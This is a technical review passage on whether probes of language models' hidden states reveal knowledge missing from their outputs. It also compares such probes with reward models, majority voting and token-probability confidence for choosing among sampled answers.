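Orgad and colleagues suggest that the mechanisms that make a model produce likely text may override those that distinguish true answers from false ones. Their experiment doesn't test this explanation. It also doesn't compare the probe with choosing answers by token probability or P(True), so it can't show whether the probe used any information missing from the model's outputs.

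### Measuring knowledge by pairs of answers

Gekhman and colleagues built their study around that comparison. They measured how well a score captures knowledge of a question with K, the share of correct–incorrect answer pairs in which the correct answer scores strictly higher. K* is 1 if K equals 1, and 0 otherwise. The full definition averages K over every wording of the question, but the study used one wording to save compute.

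An external score may use only the model's output token probabilities, while an internal score may also use its hidden states. Knowledge of a set of facts counts as hidden if some internal score has a statistically significantly higher average K than every external score.

They illustrate this by asking Gemma 2 9B, "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58.

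| Answer | Correct | Probability | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |

Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. When the answers are ranked by probability, "Volvo" outranks every wrong answer except "BMW", and "Volvo Buses" outranks none, so K is 3/8, or 0.375. When they are ranked by P(True), "Volvo Buses" outranks three wrong answers and ties with the fourth, "BMW Group", while "Volvo" outranks two, so K is 5/8, or 0.625. The probe orders all eight pairs correctly, so both K and K* are 1.

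All six of the probe's scores are below 0.5, and "Volvo" leads "BMW Group" by only 0.015, but neither affects the order.

A much simpler rule, preferring answers that repeat a word from the question, would also get K = 1 in this example. Gekhman and colleagues removed questions that contain the full reference answer, but the "Volvo Buses" question passes that filter because it contains only "Volvo". The same rule might help with questions about spouses who share a surname. Scoring every answer by its word overlap with the question would be an easy way to measure how much this repetition contributes.

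The tie in P(True) may come from rounding. The four highest values all match multiples of 1/256 to three decimals, and 1/256 is the spacing between numbers just below 1 in a common 16-bit format. If the software used that format, many answers with a P(True) near 1 would tie, and K counts every tie as a failure. Counting the tie as half a success would raise K here from 0.625 to 0.69.

### A thousand samples per question

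Gekhman and colleagues tested the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions. For each question, they collected the greedy answer and 1,000 answers sampled at temperature 1. For 64% of questions, these did not include the reference answer, so the researchers added it by hand. They dropped the roughly 8% of questions for which every sampled answer was correct.

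The internal score was a linear probe on one layer. The external scores were the answer's probability, the same probability adjusted for length, and P(True). Confidence stated as a number was left out because it had performed poorly in early experiments.

The probe had a higher average K than any external score for all three models and all four kinds of question, and every difference was statistically significant. The average relative gap was 40%, so if the best external score had ordered 50% of the pairs correctly, the probe would have ordered 70% correctly. The gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

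P(True) was the best external score in every case. Llama's gap was small because of P(True), as the two probability scores were much further behind the probe. When prompted to judge answers, Llama could therefore recognize many right ones that it was unlikely to produce. A study that compared the probe only with answer probabilities would have counted all of that ability as hidden.

### Right answers that never appear in the pool

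For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. With the reference answer added to the pool, the probe scored it above every wrong answer for 9% of all questions, even though the model had never produced it.

Gekhman and colleagues also made a stricter count, of questions where the model produced no right answer in 1,000 samples, the reference answer's probability was below 0.01, and K* was 1. These made up 7.2% of all questions. Bad luck in sampling is an unlikely explanation, because an answer with a probability of exactly 0.01 has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of not appearing in 1,000 samples.

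The 9% is also far above what random ranking would give. It is about one in six of the questions with no right answer in the pool. Based on the number of answers the judge labelled, each spouse question had about 220 different answers on average, and a random ranking of that many would put the right one first less than 1% of the time.

Another possible explanation is that the probe learned to prefer tidy, reference-style names, because its right training answers matched the reference text exactly and its wrong ones came from high-temperature sampling. The answers that the researchers added by hand also have this style. They could test this explanation by adding a *wrong* reference answer, such as the spouse of someone else in the data, and counting how often the probe ranks it first. Style probably can't explain most of the result, because samples drawn at temperature 1 also include many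 tidy names, such as "BMW".

Best-of-n can't benefit from these cases, because the probe can recognize the right answer only if something else supplies it.

### Labels for the probe but not for the outputs

The probe was trained on 2,000 labelled questions, while the external scores involved no training and P(True) relied on a single prompt. Some of the gap could therefore come from what the probe learned from the labels.

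The probe can't have learned the test facts directly from its training labels, because Gekhman and colleagues kept training and test facts separate. It could still have learned general tendencies, such as that some companies are right more often than others, because the same record label or manufacturer might be the right answer to both a training question and a test question. This can't fully explain the gap, which also appeared for spouse questions, where the same answer rarely recurs.

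Gekhman and colleagues also argue that their test is more demanding than earlier ones. A classifier that judges one answer at a time can succeed by detecting uncertainty, and knowing that an answer is wrong doesn't identify the right one. K avoids this problem by comparing many answers to the same question, but a probe could still do well by learning which kinds of answer tend to be right.

*Revealing economic facts* (2025) fits linear models to a language model's hidden states to estimate economic statistics. These estimates often beat the language model's own written ones, particularly for less common statistics. A few dozen labelled examples were enough. In a transfer test, the linear models beat the written estimates without any labels for the statistic they were estimating. The pattern held for language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, including one that reasons at length before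 answering. But a good estimate of a region's income doesn't require the language model to have stored that figure. The hidden states might represent how wealthy the region is in general, and the linear model could estimate income from that.

A fairer comparison would use the probe's training labels to fit a small classifier to the model's external scores alone, including answer probability, length, and P(True) under several prompts. The model would stay frozen, because fine-tuning it to judge its own answers would also change it. If the classifier matched the probe, the knowledge would not count as hidden under Gekhman and colleagues' definition.

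A claim that a model meets that definition is also much easier to refute than to establish. One internal score is enough, but it has to beat every possible external score, and the paper tested three. A better prompt could produce an external score that closes the gap.

### A bad threshold or a bad ranking

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) argue that most of what earlier work calls hidden knowledge is already in the model's output scores. They asked Qwen3 models to answer YES or NO to whether a conclusion followed from a list of premises. Of the 1,200 conclusions, half were valid and half differed from a valid one by a single edit.

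The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, answered YES every time, so its accuracy was 50%. A probe on its hidden states, tested on logical structures absent from its training data, had an AUROC of 0.964. But the model's margin, meaning its raw score for YES minus that for NO, had an AUROC of 0.887 without any training. The margin was usually higher for valid conclusions than for invalid ones, but it was above zero for every conclusion. When Villuri and colleagues replaced zero with a threshold fitted on other logical structures, accuracy rose to 81.0%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect, mostly by centring the margins on zero.

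This explains how a model can seem unable to do a task when its output scores contain most of the answer. It doesn't explain the gap in K, because K depends only on the order of the scores, which moving a threshold doesn't change. P(True) is also computed from a margin, the raw score for "correct" minus the raw score for "incorrect". Gekhman and colleagues had therefore already compared their probe with the kind of baseline that Villuri and colleagues recommend, and the probe still ranked answers better.

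The more relevant result is how much better the probe ranked conclusions than the margin did.

| Qwen3 model | Margin AUROC | Probe AUROC | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.887 | 0.964 | 0.076 |
| 4 billion | 0.979 | 0.989 | 0.010 |
| 8 billion | 0.980 | 0.989 | 0.008 |

The difference nearly disappears in the larger models, but the task was easy for them. The margin already scored 0.979 out of a possible 1, so no probe could improve on it by more than 0.021. Gekhman and colleagues' questions were much harder for the models they tested, whose greedy answers were right only about a fifth of the time.

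Another of Villuri and colleagues' experiments suggests that a probe may add most when the model can partly do the task. They described a path on a grid and asked the smallest model whether a given position was where the path ended. The wrong positions were the endpoints of other paths, so the position alone did not reveal the answer. On short paths, the margin's AUROC was 0.587 and the probe's was 0.704, a larger difference than on the logic task. On longer paths, both were close to chance (0.538 and 0.581). Testing this properly would require larger models and problems that are hard for them.

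On the logic task, the hidden states also held some information that the outputs did not reveal. The 4-billion-parameter model misjudged 82 conclusions, and the probe got 63% of those right. However, these AUROCs all pool conclusions from different problems, and some of the probe's success came from the conclusions alone. With the premises removed, a probe on the smallest model's hidden states still had an AUROC of 0.817.

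### Whether the model uses the signal

Even if a probe decodes information that no output score reveals, the model may not use that information to answer. Orgad et al. and Gekhman et al. only read the hidden states. To show that the model uses the information, a researcher would have to change it and see whether the answers change.

In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, Park, Pyun and Jo (2025) trained one probe to predict the right option and another to predict the option the model would choose. The first was more accurate than the model's own answers for both model families and on all the benchmarks they tried. The second often predicted the model's choice with over 90% accuracy. Hidden states can thus encode both the right option and the different option that the model is about to give. Villuri and colleagues describe how Park and colleagues then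 try to align the two signals while the model runs, which goes beyond reading the hidden states. However, the first probe was trained on labels giving the right options, so its higher accuracy doesn't by itself show that the model had worked out the right option.

The signal may also not be specific to the model. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, predicted whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own hidden states or those of another model that had read the same question. They tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Across all questions, the other model's hidden states usually worked about as well, probably because the models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. On factual questions, two models were both right or both wrong about 80% of the time.

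Ashuach and colleagues therefore also examined separately the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On these questions, a model's own hidden states gave better predictions on all three factual datasets, by about 5%, but had no advantage in maths. The overall trends were the same when they added a 32-billion-parameter model. The advantage on factual questions fits with the result of Gekhman and colleagues, who tested factual recall.

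The disagreement test exaggerates the advantage if the other model's hidden states reflect its own chance of success. A probe trained on all questions learns to use that signal because the two models usually succeed together. On the test questions, however, one model succeeds only when the other fails, so the signal misleads the probe. The probes also use only hidden states from the question, so they can't rank different answers to it. The result supports the idea that hidden states contain model-specific information about recall, but it can't confirm that they identify the right answer.

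### The gap between storage and recall in larger models

Researchers can't probe closed models such as GPT-5, but they can test whether such models give an answer in one context but not in another. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) ran this test on 13 models with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it when shown the Wikipedia text that precedes it. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer four ordinary questions about it, two of which ask for the fact in reverse. For example, a model may be able to say where Oasis played their first gig but not which band first played at that club.

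GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95% to 98% of the facts by this measure. Frontier models failed to recall 25% to 33% when they didn't reason before answering. The gap is inflated because encoding requires success on only one of two tasks, while knowledge requires success on all four questions. But the models struggled with reverse questions even though they recognized the right answers in multiple-choice form as well as they did for direct questions. Gekhman and colleagues found a similar difference between generating an answer and judging one with P(True).

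Calderon and colleagues suggest that apparently hidden knowledge may consist of facts that a model can recall in the right context. If so, it isn't strictly hidden, because a suitable prompt would bring it out. The probe's result could still be correct, but it would show that the model failed to recall the facts under one particular prompt, not that its outputs can never reveal them.

Reasoning before answering can improve recall. In Calderon and colleagues' tests, it recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models encoded but couldn't recall directly. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) compared Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B with reasoning turned on and off, drawing up to 100 samples per question. One of their two datasets has the same four kinds of question as the study of hidden knowledge. Turning reasoning on raised pass@N for every model on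 both datasets, and in some cases nearly doubled it at the higher values of N.

Some of the improvement didn't depend on what the reasoning contained. On those four kinds of question, Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy with one sample was 45.7% without reasoning and 55.4% when the researchers replaced its reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Repeating the sentence worked better than including it once, which suggests the extra computation was part of the cause. The facts the model recalled while reasoning also helped, since giving it a short list of them, without statements that gave away the answer, recovered most of the gain in pass@N even with reasoning turned off.

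The right answers missing from 1,000 direct samples may therefore be more accessible than they seem. *Thinking to Recall* uses different models and no probes, so it can't show that reasoning recovers the answers a probe would rank first. Someone could test this by letting the same model reason before it answers the questions in the 7.2% and counting how often the missing answer appears.

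## Probes compared with reward models, majority voting and the model's own confidence

A probe that reads useful information from the hidden states is still a poor choice if another method picks better answers from the same pool, or equally good ones with less work. The main alternatives are reward models, which add knowledge from their own training; majority voting, which only counts final answers; and the model's own confidence, measured from its token probabilities or stated in words.

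### Reward models of 7 to 13 billion parameters

Guo and colleagues tested SWIFT against six open reward models. Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 8B answered 500 test questions from each of six datasets, and each scorer chose from pools of 4, 16 and 64 answers. SWIFT had an advantage because it had been trained on labelled answers from the same model to the same kind of question. To allow for this, they also fine-tuned one of the reward models, EurusRM-7B, on SWIFT's training data. The table gives accuracy averaged over the three language models and three pool sizes.

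| Dataset | Best of the six reward models | EurusRM-7B before fine-tuning | EurusRM-7B after fine-tuning | SWIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition maths) | 52.9% | 51.0% | 51.1% | 57.5% |
| GSM8K | 85.4% | 84.8% | 88.4% | 89.0% |
| AQuA-RAT (multiple-choice algebra) | 70.2% | 46.5% | 67.9% | 72.8% |
| Code comprehension | 62.4% | 50.8% | 63.7% | 71.7% |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 73.8% | 73.8% | 77.8% | 80.8% |
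| CoinFlip (yes-or-no puzzles) | 72.0% | 72.0% | 93.2% | 93.3% |

A single sample was right 45.7% of the time on MATH and 71.0% on GSM8K, and SWIFT raised those rates by 12 and 18 points. On MATH, SWIFT beat the best reward model, Skywork, by an average of about six points when the two Llama models wrote the answers, but by only 1.6 when Ministral did.

The fine-tuned EurusRM-7B performed closer to SWIFT. On GSM8K with Llama 3.1 8B, it beat SWIFT by 91.2% to 89.6% with 16 samples and by 91.0% to 90.6% with 64, margins of eight questions and two questions. Across the 45 combinations of dataset, language model and pool size on the five datasets other than CoinFlip, SWIFT was ahead of the fine-tuned model in 41, tied in one and behind in three.

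### What training on the task contributes

Averaged over the six datasets, fine-tuning closed about three quarters of the gap between EurusRM-7B and SWIFT. SWIFT's lead over the untuned reward models therefore probably comes more from its training data than from reading hidden states. MATH is the exception, since fine-tuning gained only 0.1 points there and left SWIFT 6.4 points ahead. However, because of limited resources, Guo and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights, and more thorough fine-tuning might have closed more of the gap.

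Training on the task can teach a scorer which answers count as right. On CoinFlip, where guessing would be right half the time, the answers that the reward model UltraRM-13B chose from Ministral's samples were right only 11% to 14% of the time. One possible reason is that UltraRM gave higher scores to well-written answers without the boxed "Yes" or "No" that the instructions required. A scorer trained on the labels could learn to give such answers low scores.

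A scorer can also learn the mistakes of a particular model. Math-Shepherd-7B was trained on GSM8K problems, but when it was used to choose among Llama 3.2 3B's solutions, accuracy fell from 54.8% with four samples to 43.4% with 64, compared with 53.0% for a single sample. Piotrowski and colleagues cite earlier findings that text-reading verifiers do not transfer well between language models, which would explain this result.

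Probes and reward models can also be combined, and Guo and colleagues tried two methods. The first gives each candidate the worse of its two ranks and picks the candidate with the lowest number. An answer ranked first by SWIFT and fifth by the reward model gets a 5, so it loses to one ranked second and third, which gets a 3. The second method scales both sets of scores to run from 0 to 1 and averages them. Combining scorers improved accuracy on GSM8K and AQuA-RAT but not noticeably on MATH, perhaps because SWIFT was already well ahead there. It also requires running the reward model, which uses up most of the computation that SWIFT saves.

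### A text verifier and a maths specialist

Li and Zhu compared HSRM, their scorer of 2 to 3 million parameters, with two models that read text. One was EORM, a verifier of about 55 million parameters, which they trained to rank solutions from the same pools. With eight samples per problem, HSRM matched or beat EORM in 15 of 16 combinations of four Qwen3 models and four maths datasets, and beat it in all six comparisons that used Llama models.

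| Language model | Dataset | HSRM | EORM | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GSM8K | 48.4% | 40.3% | 72.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GSM8K | 81.1% | 75.1% | 93.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 88.3% | 85.2% | 96.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | MATH-500 | 30.1% | 26.5% | 61.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | MATH-500 | 47.9% | 43.4% | 76.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH-500 | 56.8% | 52.3% | 87.1% |

EORM is a weak baseline despite its size. It has only two transformer layers and apparently had to learn both language and mathematics from a few hundred problems. Both scorers also fell well below the ceiling on MATH-500. For about 30% of Llama 3.1 8B's problems there, the pool contained a correct solution that HSRM did not select.

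The other rival, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, is a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. Li and Zhu used its score for the last step and did not retrain it on their data. HSRM nearly matched it on GSM8K, but there was little room for a difference. With the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3, HSRM reached 95.8%, and even the best surface feature reached 95.4%.

The process reward model outperformed HSRM on the harder datasets, most of all on problems from AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students. HSRM had only 20 AIME problems to train on, and it could learn nothing from any whose 64 solutions were all wrong. Its best-of-8 accuracy on the 70 test problems was between 9.1% and 21.7%, and for three of the four Qwen3 models it did no better than the best surface feature. The process reward model had far more parameters and extensive training on the steps of maths solutions,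 so the comparison doesn't show whether the hidden states lack the information needed for hard problems or whether HSRM had too few examples to find it.

SWIFT's results on MATH don't settle this either, because Guo and colleagues trained it on 6,000 problems but did not test it against this specialist. Together, the two studies suggest that a probe trained on plenty of labels from the task can beat a general reward model, but that a specialist reward model is the safer choice for hard maths when labels are scarce.

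### Majority voting

Neither Guo and colleagues nor Li and Zhu report results for majority voting, even in their appendices. This is a serious omission, because majority voting needs no training, and most of their datasets have short final answers that are easy to count.

Piotrowski and colleagues compared LiLaVe, their decision-tree scorer, with majority voting. They sampled up to 16 solutions per question from Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 1. The questions were linear equations, competition maths and two versions of GSM-Symbolic, which generates new problems from GSM8K templates. With larger pools of solutions, picking the one LiLaVe scored highest was less accurate than majority voting.

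LiLaVe's across-question AUROC on the same kinds of question was between 0.78 and 0.93, so a high AUROC did not guarantee good selection. Piotrowski and colleagues suggest that LiLaVe overrated some wrong solutions, and that a larger pool is more likely to contain such a solution. Majority voting is less vulnerable to this because an overrated solution gets only one vote.

In contrast, Orgad and colleagues found that their probe usually matched or beat majority voting with 30 samples. The two studies used different probes and questions, so there is no single explanation for the difference. One likely factor is how often the most common answer is correct. If it usually is, a probe has few errors to fix and may overrule correct majorities. But when a model keeps making the same mistake, majority voting returns that mistake even if some of the other samples are correct.

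Majority voting also needs answers that software can group. This is hard for programs and explanations, because two correct programs or two good explanations may have almost no text in common. A probe can score such answers without deciding which of them are equivalent.

### Weighting votes by the probe's score

Weighted majority voting combines a probe with majority voting. It adds up the probe's scores for all solutions that reach the same final answer, then returns the answer with the highest total.

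| Final answer | Probe scores | Votes | Highest score | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 | 3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 36 | 0.7, 0.6 | 2 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| 40 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Majority voting returns 42, best-of-n returns 40 and weighted voting returns 36. The solution ending in 40 has the highest score, but the two solutions ending in 36 have fairly high scores that add up to more. Three solutions end in 42, but the probe gives each a low probability of being correct.

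Weighted voting was the most accurate of the three methods on all four of Piotrowski and colleagues' datasets, at every pool size. Its margin was largest on competition maths. On both versions of GSM-Symbolic, weighted voting was only slightly more accurate than ordinary majority voting, and the difference shrank as the pool grew.

Weighted voting is also safer than best-of-n if the probe is poor at selection. If the probe gives all six solutions the same score, weighted voting returns the majority answer, while best-of-n has to choose at random.

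Unlike best-of-n, weighted voting depends on the level of the scores as well as their order. Adding 1 to every score in the example changes the totals to 3.5 for 42, 3.3 for 36 and 1.9 for 40, so the majority answer wins again. HSRM's training loss does not fix the overall level of its scores, so they would have to be converted before they could serve as weights.

### Sampling more only when the first score is low

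A probe can also reduce the number of samples. Piotrowski and colleagues call one such method conditional majority voting. The model first writes one answer at temperature 0. If LiLaVe's score is above a threshold, that answer is final. Otherwise, the model writes n more answers at temperature 1 and a majority vote determines the final answer.

Suppose 300 of 1,000 questions score below the threshold and n is 16. The model writes 1,000 first answers and 4,800 more, or 5,800 in total. Majority voting with 16 samples on every question would need 16,000. On linear equations and GSM-Symbolic, Piotrowski and colleagues show that the conditional method, with suitable settings, was more accurate than ordinary majority voting with the same total number of samples, over a wide range of totals. The best threshold and n depend on that total, so users would have to choose them on separate labelled questions.

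For this purpose, across-question AUROC is the relevant measure, so even a probe that reads only the question might do.

Piotrowski and colleagues used the same idea for self-correction, in which the model reviews its answer and may change it. Asking Llama to review every answer lowered accuracy by 15 to 30 percentage points because it changed many right answers to wrong ones. Asking it to review only answers with low LiLaVe scores raised accuracy clearly on linear equations and the harder version of GSM-Symbolic, and slightly on the other two datasets. The best score threshold ranged from 0.41 to 0.81 across the datasets. They picked these thresholds using the same results they report, so the gains are probably somewhat overstated.

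An answer is also more likely to be right when 15 out of 16 samples agree on it than when only four do. Kirin found that once the agreement among finished samples was known, a probe on the early tokens added nothing measurable to decisions about when to abstain. Preliminary results from Piotrowski and colleagues also suggest that probe scores and agreement carry some of the same information, since later samples varied more when LiLaVe gave the first answer a low score. A probe is therefore most useful for judging reliability before the other samples exist, when it can still save the compute needed to generate them.

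### Token probabilities and stated confidence

Piotrowski and colleagues also compared LiLaVe with two measures of Llama 3.1 8B's own confidence. One was the sum of the log-probabilities of an answer's last few tokens. They chose the number of tokens that worked best on each dataset, which favours this measure. The other was the model's rating of its confidence from 1 to 10 when asked. The table gives across-question AUROC.

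| Dataset | LiLaVe | Token log-probabilities | Rating from 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| GSM-Symbolic | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| GSM-Symbolic, harder version | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Linear equations | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| MATH-500 | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.79 |

Leaving aside two 8-billion-parameter reward models, LiLaVe did best on all five datasets. It beat one of the reward models on four datasets and the other on two. The methods could rank differently when scoring answers to the same question.

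Ratings from 1 to 10 are poorly suited to selection because a model may rate most of its answers 8 or 9, leaving several tied at the top. P(True) avoids most of these ties because it is a probability, so it can separate an answer at 0.93 from one at 0.97 even if the model would rate both 9. It also doesn't require the model to state its confidence as a number, which the model gets little practice doing from ordinary text.

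The evidence on factual questions fits this explanation. P(True) was the best output-based score in all of Gekhman and colleagues' comparisons, which left out the model's stated numerical confidence because it did poorly in early tests. So a probe that beats only stated confidence on factual questions has not beaten the best output-based score.

### Choosing among programs

Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues (2025) report in *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* that P(True) does much worse on code. They tested four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters: Mistral, CodeLlama, Qwen2.5-Coder and OpenCoder. To build their probe, they take pairs of one right and one wrong program for the same task, subtract one program's hidden state at the last token from the other's, and find the direction along which these differences vary most. A new program's score is the dot product of its hidden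 state with that direction.

This method may discard useful information. Before finding the direction, it subtracts the average difference between programs' hidden states from each one. If each difference is the right program's state minus the wrong one's, that average is the direction from wrong programs to right ones, so subtracting it removes that direction.

In the first test, each model had to pick the benchmark's reference solution from four programs. The other three were failed attempts by other language models. On BigCodeBench, which contains realistic tasks using many software libraries, the probe fitted on other BigCodeBench tasks picked the right program 50% to 56% of the time. P(True) and a verbalized confidence with seven levels were right at most 41% of the time. Average token log-probability was right only 5% to 6% of the time, below the 25% expected by chance.

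Log-probability can only do that badly if the right programs differ systematically from the wrong ones. The right program was always the benchmark's reference solution, and the wrong ones always came from language models, which probably write code that is more predictable to other language models. The probe trained on pairs of a reference solution and a failed attempt, so it may have learned to use the same difference in style to recognize who wrote a program.

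The second test is closer to ordinary use. Each model wrote ten programs per task at temperature 1, and each method picked one of the ten. The table shows results averaged over the four models. RankEF is a separate ranking model trained on the results of running programs. MBPP+ is a set of beginner-level tasks.

| Method | HumanEval (121 tasks) | BigCodeBench (367 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 53.7% | 4.6% |
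| Average token log-probability | 57.5% | 4.4% |
| Verbalized confidence, seven levels | 36.8% | 4.0% |
| P(True) | 38.6% | 4.3% |
| Probe fitted on the same benchmark | 56.4% | 3.5% |
| Probe fitted on MBPP+ | 41.1% | 5.2% |
| Probe fitted on synthetic tasks | 59.5% | 5.5% |
| RankEF | 56.6% | 5.4% |

The probe fitted on BigCodeBench, which had done very well in the first test, now did worse than random choice for all four models. This would be expected if it had learned to recognize reference solutions, since the new pools contained none. The probe fitted on five synthetic tasks had the highest average on both benchmarks, but it led token log-probability by only two points on HumanEval. Few of the differences between methods were statistically significant.

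Sampling ten programs may not have been worthwhile. A single program written at temperature 0.2 was right 59.9% of the time on HumanEval, averaged over the four models. The best probe, choosing among ten programs written at temperature 1, reached 59.5%. Ribeiro and colleagues report larger gains when they count a task as solved if any of the top few programs passes, but those gains don't help a user who wants one program.

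P(True) and verbalized confidence did much worse than random choice on HumanEval. This may be because checking a program takes much more work than recognizing a familiar fact, and the model has to finish checking before it writes a one-word verdict. The prompts may also have contributed, since the study used only one for each method.

### Labels, memory and computation

The table compares what each method needs once the model has written its answers.

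| Method | Labelled answers the user must collect | Access to the language model | Extra work for each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | None | Text | Comparing final answers |
| P(True) | None | Token probabilities | Another run of the language model |
| Downloaded reward model | None | Text | A run of a model with 7 to 13 billion parameters |
| SWIFT | 48,000 per dataset | Hidden states | Two weighted sums per token |
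| HSRM on GSM8K | 32,000 | Hidden states | A run of a network with 2 to 3 million parameters |

The reward models that Guo and colleagues tested were trained on far more data than SWIFT was, between 160,000 and 1.5 million answers each. But their developers only had to train them once, and anyone can now download them. A probe needs new labels for each language model, and often for each task. These labels are easy to get for maths problems with known answers, but take a lot of work when people have to judge every response.

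HSRM's weights take up 4 to 7 MB, compared with about 15 GB for the process reward model. Li and Zhu estimate that HSRM also needs about 100,000 times less arithmetic per solution. A network performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so SWIFT needs about 540,000 operations per token on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 14 billion for a 7-billion-parameter reward model.

The saving on the whole job is much smaller, because the language model still has to generate the answers. A 7-billion-parameter reward model uses nearly as much arithmetic to process an answer as an 8-billion-parameter language model uses to generate it, so replacing the reward model with a probe saves a little under half of the total arithmetic. With a 1.7-billion-parameter language model and the 7.6-billion-parameter process reward model, the saving is about 80%. The saving in time is usually smaller, because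 a model can process all the tokens of a finished answer at once but has to generate them one by one.

A fair comparison would use the compute saved by a probe to sample more answers. In the example where an 8-billion-parameter model generates the answers, the compute needed to sample 16 answers and score them with a reward model would be enough to sample about 30 and score them with a probe. Neither Guo and colleagues nor Li and Zhu compare methods using the same total compute.

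Hidden states also take up memory. SWIFT reads 135,168 numbers per token from Llama 3.1 8B, so 64 answers of 300 tokens each would take about 5 GB at two bytes per number. SWIFT's score is one running sum divided by another, so if the software can run SWIFT during generation, it can discard each token's hidden states after updating the two sums. HSRM needs only the hidden states at the ends of steps, which take up at most about 1 MB per solution even for the largest Qwen3.

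Piotrowski and colleagues warn that extracting hidden states can slow generation significantly in practice. A probe can also lose its speed advantage if it needs a special prompt. Ribeiro and colleagues put each finished program into a prompt about its correctness, which takes another run of the language model. Their probe took 0.40 seconds per task, compared with 0.20 for RankEF. But fitting the probe took under four seconds, while RankEF needed 162 hours of GPU time to generate its data and train.

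### Models that reveal only token scores

People who use a closed model through a company's interface can't access its hidden states. Some interfaces have provided logits, the raw scores a model gives to possible next tokens, or probabilities calculated from them. Guo and colleagues therefore trained a version of SWIFT that uses only logits.

| Dataset | SWIFT on hidden states | SWIFT on logits | Best of the six reward models |
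|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 57.5% | 52.8% | 52.9% |
| GSM8K | 89.0% | 85.8% | 85.4% |
| AQuA-RAT | 72.8% | 69.9% | 70.2% |

Probes that read logits instead of hidden states scored 3 to 5 points lower but still matched the best untuned reward model on each dataset. This is partly to be expected, because a language model computes its logits directly from the last layer's hidden state, and the full set of logits, one for every token in the vocabulary, preserves most of the information in that state.

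Guo and colleagues tested this version only on the same three open models, where every logit is available. Accuracy could be lower on closed models if the interface returns probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, because the scorer would have much less information.

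## How accuracy changes with the number of samples

Best-of-N returns a right answer only if the pool of samples contains one and the probe gives it the top score. The chance that the pool contains a right answer (pass@N) usually rises with N and never falls. But a larger pool also contains more wrong answers that the probe might score too highly, so accuracy can level off or even fall.

### Two samples

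Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability p, and a user draws two independent samples. Both are right with probability p², and then the choice doesn't matter. Exactly one is right with probability 2p(1 − p), and the probe then picks it with probability A, its within-question AUROC on that question. If scores never tie,

accuracy = p² + 2p(1 − p)A

With p = 0.4 and A = 0.75, accuracy is 0.16 + 0.48 × 0.75 = 0.52, compared with 0.40 for a single sample and 0.64 for pass@2.

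The probe closes exactly half of the gap between the accuracy of a single sample, 0.40, and that of perfect selection, 0.64. Subtracting p from the formula gives the probe's gain over a single sample, p(1 − p)(2A − 1), where A is its AUROC. Perfect selection would gain p(1 − p), so the probe closes a fraction 2A − 1 of the gap. A probe with an AUROC of 0.7, roughly what Li and Zhu's scorer reached on GSM8K, would close about 40% of it. The formula also holds with ties if the selector breaks them at random.

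Each question contributes to the accuracy gain in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that a sampled answer is correct. This is 0.25 for a question the model gets right half the time and about 0.01 for one it gets right 99% of the time. The probe's ranking therefore matters most on questions of medium difficulty.

### Why AUROC is not enough for large pools

In a larger pool, a right answer has to outscore more wrong answers to be chosen. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested language models that judge the work of research agents and found them less accurate at picking the verified reference from a set of candidates than at comparing it with a single alternative.

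How much accuracy suffers depends on which wrong answers get the highest scores. Suppose a question has only three possible answers.

| Answer | Chance per sample | Probe score |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 0.30 | 0.7 |
| Common error | 0.65 | 0.5 |
| Rare error | 0.05 | 0.9 |

The right answer outscores 65 of every 70 wrong ones, so the within-question AUROC is 0.93. Best-of-N succeeds if the pool contains the right answer and no rare error. The probability that a pool has no rare error is 0.95^N. Subtracting the probability that it consists entirely of common errors, 0.65^N, gives an accuracy of 0.95^N − 0.65^N.

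| N | Best-of-n accuracy | Pass@N |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| 6 | 0.66 | 0.88 |
| 16 | 0.44 | 0.997 |
| 64 | 0.04 | > 0.999 |

Accuracy peaks at six samples. A pool of 64 samples almost certainly includes the right answer, but 96% of the time it also includes the rare error, which the probe picks whenever the pool contains it.

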